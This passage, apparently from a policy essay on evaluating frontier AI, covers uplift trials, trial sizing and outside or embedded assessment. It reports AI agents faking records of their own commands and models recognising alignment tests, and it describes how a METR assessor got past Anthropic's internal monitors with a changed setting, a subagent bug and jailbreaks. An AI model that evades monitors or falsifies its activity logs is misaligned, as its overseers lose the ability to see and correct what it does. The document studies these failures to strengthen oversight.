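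After a second attempt, the paper gives totals of four and three, although its account of the attempts adds up to only two for the internet group. The researchers concluded that the task wasn't resolving enough, because people could mostly do it without AI. (Staff had also helped participants who got stuck.)

The results for each segment were more informative than the totals. Five of the six first-attempt failures happened on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria and switch on production. In an earlier version of the study, a model that could see and talk often told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have, a problem that a written exam wouldn't have revealed.

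Gupta and colleagues had specialists grade written plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The specialists rated each stage for accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success. Plans can cover stages that would be too dangerous to rehearse, but a good plan doesn't prove that its author could carry it out. CSIS makes the same distinction about a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus. The 2025 laboratory trial is a reason not to assume that the odds of completing such a procedure improved equally.

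### Compared with what

A benchmark report may include an average for experts, but measuring uplift also requires comparing what an attacker can do with and without the new model. Suppose 5% of novices finish a task with the internet alone, 12% with a publicly available model, and 15% with the new model. The new model raises the completion rate by ten percentage points compared with the internet alone, but by only three compared with the publicly available model.

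The three-point difference is more relevant to the effect of this release, but an evaluator whose only baseline is the latest rival model will not see the full ten-point difference.

Keeping the comparison group from using AI is hard. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally to study. Leaving those four out didn't change the conclusions. If more people had cheated, the two groups would have been more alike, and the model would have looked less helpful than it was.

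When participants get access to the model also matters. In the Amazon study, one group planned with the model from the start, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it and then revised their plans with it on a second day. This separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. But no group revised its plan without the model, so part of any improvement on the second day might have come from having another day to work on the plan.

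### How hard to try

Elicitation and budget should match the attacker's, since the harness alone can change a result considerably. If the attacker is a novice, the evaluation should also reflect a novice's skill with AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment. This may be realistic for beginners, but it's a poor guide to what practised users could do. A trial could include a third group with much more training in using AI.

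For cyberattacks, where an attacker can often retry cheaply, OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success along with the success rate. If each attempt costs $50 and 2% succeed, the cost is:

$50 / 0.02 = $2,500 per success

The 2% is less reassuring than it looks, because many criminals could spend $2,500. The same calculation is less useful for laboratory work, where a failed attempt may use up weeks and scarce materials.

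### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 5% of novices can finish a harmless laboratory task with the internet, and the developer would add biology filters if the model raised this to 15%. It randomly assigns people to two equal groups. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the trial's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model makes no difference. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

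n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, counting errors in either direction, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With the example's figures:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 137

A slightly more exact formula gives 141, so the trial needs about 140 people per group, or 280 in all. Smaller trials miss a lot:

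| People per group | Chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% | Smallest rise from 5% that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | To about 31% |
| 75 | 54% | To about 20% |
| 140 | About 80% | To about 15% |
| 430 | Over 99% | To about 10% |

With 30 people per group, the developer would miss a tripling of the success rate about three times out of four. The 75-person row roughly matches the size of each group in the 2025 trial. Detecting a doubling, from 5% to 10%, takes about 430 people per group because the difference is half as large as for a tripling and is squared in the formula.

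The success rates that go into the formula are hard to guess. Hong and colleagues based theirs on pilot simulations, which were far too optimistic. Experts and experienced forecasters did better, predicting that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them, but they were still too high. Even with the forecasters' figures, a trial with the same 90% power and one-sided test would have needed about 115 people per group, rather than the roughly 75 it had. People also drop out. In that trial, 25 of 153 left early or missed too many sessions, so a developer that wants 280 people to finish the course should probably recruit about 330.

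*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for novel claims about cause and effect. At that rate, the example trial would need about 233 people per group. The stricter standard makes sense for a scientific claim that others will build on, but when a trial informs a safety decision, applying the standard without enlarging the trial makes it more likely to miss a real danger.

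Romero-Severson and colleagues reject this approach, arguing that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much, and success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They would rather collect detailed measurements and observations at each stage. They are right that a small study can show how help works, as theirs did with the red button. But it can't show that help is rare or small, which a developer needs to show if it wants to release a model based on a reassuring result.

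Researchers can also get more data from a few participants by giving each of them several tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a statistically significant benefit from using AI agents in a study with only five participants, who tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers. The researchers caution that the small sample limits how far the result generalises.

### Deciding before the results arrive

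Suppose the 280-person trial ends with seven successes out of 140 without the model and 14 out of 140 with it. The success rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points. The developer would not have to add filters if its rule required them only when the model makes a statistically significant difference, but it would if the rule required them unless the trial excludes a rise of ten points. If it chooses between these rules after seeing the results, it canSc choose whether to add filters.

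Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle such disagreements at the design stage. They think a good threshold is reasonably easy to measure, closely connected to the harm, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. They also warn that tests that are too strict can lead to needless restrictions and make people distrust the test when a real danger appears.

The Amazon results show that the choice of threshold can change which areas raise concern. By one measure, the study found expert-level instructions across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, so a rule based on the quality of the instructions could have raised concern in all four areas. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological weapons, the one area where a rule based on uplift raised concern. The researchers recommend treating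 early warning signs separately from confirmed risks, which is sensible as long as the company follows up the warning signs.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers record their methods and scoring rules before testing begins. The Forum adds that this may sometimes be undesirable, because evaluators often discover flaws in the design only after they start. The Forum represents developers, who benefit from this flexibility, but the problem it describes is real. A reasonable compromise is to let evaluators make changes, recording the date and reason for each, until someone learns which results belong to which group.

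### Testing the safeguards separately

If novices do no better with the finished product than without it, its filters may have worked, or the model may be unable to provide useful help. The developer needs to know which, because someone may later get around the filters. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers distinguish capability evaluations, which test whether protections are necessary, from attempts by specialists to defeat the protections, which test whether they are sufficient.

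The example trial should therefore use a model without filters. A separate team should then attack the filters with the skills and budget of the chosen attacker. OpenAI notes that a budget that is too small can hide a serious weakness, and one that is too large can exaggerate the danger. Standard suites usually measure how often a model refuses requests that nobody has worked hard to disguise, so their refusal rates can't replace this test.

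### What to report, and who signs

A report on the example trial should give the interval as well as the success rates, and state what the trial didn't test. The trial tested novices working alone, for a limited time, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped, so it left out trained biologists, teams, and people who had to obtain their own materials. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators usually test one model at a time, though an attacker might combine two with different strengths. It also suggests giving results an expiry date, since users keep finding better ways to prompt a model after its release.

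The report should also cover anything that might have distorted the result. When Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test, the model answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of those samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised it was in an alignment test. A reader who saw only the correct answers would be too confident about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

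Finally, someone has to be accountable for the judgement. The Frontier Model Forum describes a decision-maker who is separate from the testing team, can stop a release, and formally accepts the remaining risk. It presents this as typical practice, not as a duty. A standard suite produces a score without requiring anyone to take responsibility for interpreting it, and this omission may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

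### What it costs

The cost depends mostly on how many people take part and for how long:

| Test | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of benchmark scores | Few, since most of it is automatic | Days |
| Test for a bottleneck, near a threshold | Specialists | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something looks worrying |
| Expert baseline for ABC-Bench | Biologists, who supplied 34 usable answers | 175 working hours |
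| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices, with observers | About three days per attempt, after months of planning |
| Laboratory trial of 2025 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of sessions |

The first two rows come from the Frontier Model Forum. Liu and colleagues paid experts $200 per finished task, so the 34 answers in the expert baseline cost about $6,800 in fees. That is low enough to make cost a weak reason for a company to omit an expert baseline for a computer-based task.

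Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours. If 280 people followed the same schedule, the total would be about 41,400 hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would come to roughly $1 million, before the cost of staff, materials and a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous work. A three-day task would cost much less, but it would cover less of what an attacker has to do.

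Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out during the trial, and participants got access to both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version, which makes the results easier to interpret but means they describe an older model. In September 2026, Anthropic released two major models three weeks apart, which is too short a gap for any company to run an eight-week trial.

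### Screening first

Purpose-built tests are expensive, often secret and hard to compare, and their designers can bias them. Using a standard suite to decide which models need deeper tests partly addresses these problems. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may set in advance how large an improvement in benchmark scores calls for a closer look.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a deep test catches 90% of the dangerous ones it examines. A quick screen flags 30% of the safe models by mistake. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the results are:

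| Arrangement | Deep tests needed | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Deep test for every model | 1,000 | 90 |
| Screen that flags 90% of dangerous models | 360 | 81 |
| Screen that flags 50% of dangerous models | 320 | 45 |

The good screen avoids nearly two-thirds of the deep tests and misses nine more dangerous models, while the poor screen saves only slightly more work and misses 45 more. The deep test can't catch a model that never reaches it, so a screen should err towards sending too many models forward, which the Forum also favours.

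General benchmarks may be adequate for screening small, ordinary models, but they are less suitable for models trained specifically on biological data. The Frontier Model Forum makes an exception for such models. It also advises consulting specialists about new kinds of ability, such as help with laboratory work through images or sound, even when a model's general scores are modest.

Screening saves the least testing on the most capable models, because they score near the top of many benchmarks and nearly all need deeper tests. Companies also most want to release these models quickly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running large trials periodically and applying the results to similar models. This would spread the cost, but someone would have to judge which models are similar, probably from the same benchmarks used for screening. A developer can also release a model with strict safeguards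 while the trial continues, and loosen them only if the results justify it.

A shared first stage would give outsiders some scores to compare, but the deeper tests would still differ between companies. If the companies agreed on a few features, such as the definition of a novice and the internet-only baseline, the results of these tests would be easier to compare even if the tasks differed.

Secrecy is partly avoidable too. Gupta and colleagues published their rules for choosing participants, their list of stages and their grading scales, so readers can criticise the design without seeing an attack plan. Readers still can't check the plans or whether the specialists graded them well.

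The designer's bias is the hardest objection to answer. A developer can announce its threshold in advance and still choose a task so difficult that almost nobody finishes it, with or without the model. The trial would then probably find no significant difference, and the procedure would still look proper. A pilot study would expose the problem if the developer had to publish the pilot's success rates before the main trial, while outsiders could still object.

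## What outside assessment adds and what it needs

An outside assessor can object to a badly chosen task or a weak harness before anyone relies on the result, but the objection does little good if the developer ignores it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence that AI companies act on outsiders' findings, but found little.

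### How often companies respond in public

The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning that a study had found something about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible safety hazard. They used the developers' own safety frameworks to define a hazard, which makes it harder for a company to dismiss a finding as irrelevant.

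The researchers also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 findings met them. For each, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. For 154 of the 179, or 86.0%, the researchers found no such response. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

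This doesn't prove that companies ignored 154 serious problems. A company counts as not responding if it fixed a fault quietly or announced the fix without mentioning the report behind it. Some companies may have had good reasons to reject a finding, and others may have needed more time, since the newest reports came out only about three months before the study. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies handle AI risks, also relied on public documents and says it probably underestimated what companies do. Public documents can also overstate what a company does, because it may acknowledge a risk without having reduced it.

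Companies would need to have quietly dealt with at least 65 of the 154 for most of the 179 findings to have had a proper response. They may have done so, but a regulator or customer can't tell a quiet repair from neglect, so these repairs don't make companies more accountable.

Developers describe a fairly modest purpose for outside assessment. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says they can help confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supplement its expertise. An assessor could do all of this without having any power to make the company fix problems.

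### What an assessor has to be given

Assessors need enough access to produce findings that merit a response. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, the assessor sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. This can still be a thorough test if the company switches off its filters and supplies a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives a full view and lets the assessor train the model further.

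If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100 tries, an assessor who can only read its replies needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). An assessor who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. An assessor who can train the model further can also find out what it could do for a thief who stole it and trained away its refusals.

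Information such as the company's own test results, the training data and the design of the safeguards helps an assessor find gaps in the company's testing and avoid repeating work the company has already done.

Time is often the scarcest of the three. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests and ended up with four days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With so little time, a tester can run tests it has already built but will struggle to design new ones or rerun one that went wrong.

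Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels and match them to phrases in the European code of practice, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Phrase in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
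| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "more innovative" |

The match with the code is the researchers' own reading, and the EU's AI Office may not share it. The last row implies that a company that wants to cite an outside test as a reason to release a model should arguably provide white-box access, but outside assessors usually get only black-box access.

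Companies have real security reasons for limiting assessors' access. An assessor can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and design, and someone who knows how a filter works can get past it more easily. An assessor who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Many of the remedies are ordinary, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms. A company can also let assessors run certain analyses through an interface without handing over the model itself. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts to develop a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access. Such a matrix could help a company refuse one risky kind of access without refusing all of them.

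### How much an audit can establish

Even an assessor with generous access has to take some things on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see how much. AALs describe the confidence an audit can support, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what the company hands over.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
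|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly what one system is like | Yes, as the best of existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | More about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and examines systems, processes and risks throughout the company | How the company as a whole manages its risks | No |
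| AAL-4 | Does the same to the highest standard | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything significant | No |

Even a good audit in 2026 can't rule out that the developer misled its auditor. Audits at the lower levels are still useful because most errors aren't deceptions. But two companies could both advertise an "independent audit" when one auditor mostly read what the company sent and the other checked it. Publishing each audit's level would let readers tell the two apart.

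Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has selected, and to state the assumptions behind each conclusion. If one of those assumptions stops being true, the conclusion should lapse automatically.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would benefit if outside assessment became standard practice. Casper also contributed to both January papers and led the Belfer study, so these works did not independently reach the shared conclusion that assessors need more access.

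### What METR found inside Anthropic

Some of the most important facts about a developer concern how it uses and monitors its own models. Companies use these models to write code and run experiments, often with fewer restrictions than the public version has, and rely on monitoring software to detect misbehaving agents. An assessor who tests the model from outside learns nothing about whether the monitoring works.

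In an embedded assessment, outsiders work within the company, usually in its offices, with access like that of an employee. Charnock and colleagues, in their separate paper on this approach, describe METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first at a frontier developer. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several faults:

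- The system decided what to monitor partly by checking whether activity came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as though it came from elsewhere, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it.
- Because of a bug, the monitors missed the activity of subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands out parts of its work.
- Basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when METR warned them about the attack.

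METR described the fault in the setting as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A questionnaire probably wouldn't have revealed it either, since staff can't report a gap they don't know about.

Figures a company supplies can be accurate but misleading. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic, but its monitors of models' reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The kind of activity that goes unmonitored matters more than the amount, and an assessor inside the company can ask what it was.

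Insiders can also examine a model while the company is training it. During one phase of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 said it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model might later stop saying such things without changing its behaviour, and someone who tested only the finished version would not know it had ever said them. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model called Hacker-Opus, although the model readily took part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders who saw only the alignment test results would have been falsely reassured.

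The pilot covered only part of one company's monitoring, and METR's account doesn't mention any check on whether alerts reached a person in time to prevent harm. Monitoring systems also change constantly, so the results may have soon become outdated.

### From a pledge to a pilot

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised an outside team ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

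Six days after Amodei's promise, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The evaluators will test models and safeguards, among other work, although many details were still undecided. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators. Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. This principle is right, but it would be easier to enforce if the announcement had said what Anthropic must do when an evaluator finds a fault.

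On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with different jobs: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting credit by exploiting flaws in the scoring).

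The conditions are much tighter than an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI itself says that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, but these points come from the announcements of OpenAI and the assessors.)

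NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. If an OpenAI employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't report a problem discreetly through Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

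In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but says it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. Assessors could learn a good deal from six weeks on a company's alignment tests, as METR did in three weeks.

### Goodwill and money

A developer that invites assessors can stop inviting them, schedule their visit for a quiet period, or sign a contract that lets it withdraw before they publish. These powers may affect an assessor's conduct even if the developer never uses them, because an assessor who publishes a harsh report risks losing the next invitation.

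Outside assessors also do less of the testing than readers of model reports might think. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 model reports and found that the developers had done 68% themselves, which leaves about 166, or roughly two per report. The same few outside organisations appear repeatedly, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate.

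Refusing payment makes an outside assessor only partly independent of the companies it assesses. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR has also disclosed that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship" with the companies. However it is funded, METR can't study unreleased models if the companies exclude it.

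Accenture has a more obvious conflict. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. Even with the government or pooled funding that Anthropic favours in the long term, an assessor would need a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw.

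### Too few assessors, too many secrets

Few organisations can do this work. Staff who move into a developer's offices aren't available to test other models before release, so embedded assessment could weaken ordinary outside testing for a while. Dividing the work may help. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a forum post, points out that generating evidence and judging what all the evidence implies probably take different skills. For example, security specialists could try to break the monitors, and a separate group could weigh their results with the other evidence. The second group wouldn't need to know how to break a monitor, but it would need enough independence to say that the evidence was inadequate.

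AI companies may want confidentiality for legal as well as commercial reasons. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company may fear that an assessor's notes will be used in a lawsuit. It therefore makes sense for the company and the assessor to agree in advance on how to handle sensitive documents. But the fear of a lawsuit does little to justify keeping the conclusions secret, since exposing faults is part of an assessor's job.

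*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to the company and to the body that oversees the assessors. The public would get a structured statement of what the assessment covered, its overall result and its limitations. The oversight body is the most important recipient because it is outside the company and would know if the public statement left out the worst finding.

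### Access and evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an objection that would apply even if every assessor were independent and well funded. Assessors who are given access may still learn little about whether a model is safe.

METR and Redwood Research ran into this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days on site but stayed for six. The roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries were far more than a few people could read, so they used AI agents, which cost about $400,000 to run. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

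The records were also flawed, so even an investigator with every file OpenAI kept could have had an incomplete and partly false account. The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking the record of their own commands.

Outside assessors get evidence from their access when they use it to run a test that the company could fail. METR's pilot meets this standard because the monitors could miss the disguised activity. Interviews and meetings are more useful for deciding what to test. An assessor's report should state what the assessor tried, what would have counted as a failure, and what the company declined to show.

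### Keeping the responsibility with the developer

Outside assessment can weaken accountability if a company treats it as transferring responsibility to the assessors. In the hypothetical attack on a hospital, the developer could say independent experts had examined its model, and the experts could say they had reported a weakness but had no power over the release. Four requirements would make it harder for both to escape blame.

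The first is a reply to every adverse finding by a fixed date. The company could describe a fix, explain why it thinks the assessor is wrong, or say that it has decided to accept the risk. Because companies could no longer stay silent, a later version of the Belfer study would have far fewer ambiguous cases. The burden looks manageable, since 211 adverse findings in 42 months is about five a month for the whole industry. Better access would produce more findings, but if a company received too many to answer, the problems found would be more serious than the work of replying.

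Someone with authority also has to be responsible for responding to the findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if the company did not resolve them. The employee should be able to delay a release, because otherwise they would be there only to take the blame.

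The assessor must be able to publish without the developer's permission. The same paper proposes detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable conclusions, and the assessor would tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. Developers could fairly ask for time to repair a weakness before attackers read about it. A fixed limit on the delay could stop them from using it to block publication.

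Finally, the assessor should test the repair. Suppose an assessor reports that a monitor misses subagents, and the company replies within 30 days that it has fixed the bug. The assessor should then run the same activity and variations of it through the monitor, since a narrow patch might catch only the original example. Without this step, the company is again the only judge of its own work. After its pilot at Anthropic, METR had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

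These requirements could also become routine, with lawyers writing careful replies that contain no commitments. Requiring each reply to state what has changed and how the assessor can check it would make this harder.

### How a nuclear regulator does it

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal rules modelled on those bodies' rules could make companies respond more consistently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a good example from energy because it also places outsiders inside the organisations it oversees.

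| | Nuclear power plant | AI developer with a voluntary assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | At least two resident inspectors at each plant, by law | Whatever the contract allows |
| Reply to a finding | A notice of violation can demand a written reply, normally within 20 days or another stated period, with the corrective steps and a date for full compliance | No duty unless the contract creates one |
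| Follow-up | Inspectors can return to check the repair | Depends on another invitation or a continuing contract |
| If the company refuses | Fines, or suspension or loss of its licence | The assessor can publish, if the contract permits |
| Payment | Plants pay fees to the commission and can't choose their inspectors | The developer, the assessor's donors, or both |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has an easier task than AI assessors in one respect, because engineers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how advanced AI models might. Its inspectors still miss problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over several years, while the commission's resident inspectors were working at the plant.

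But the commission had the power to act once the damage was found. It kept the reactor closed for about two years, until it was satisfied with the repairs and how the company ran the plant, and later fined the operator $5.45 million. The operator's licence made it responsible for the reactor, so it couldn't defend itself by saying that inspectors had been on site all along. An AI developer's assessor can report an equally serious fault, but the developer decides whether to stop unless a regulator or the company's own board intervenes.
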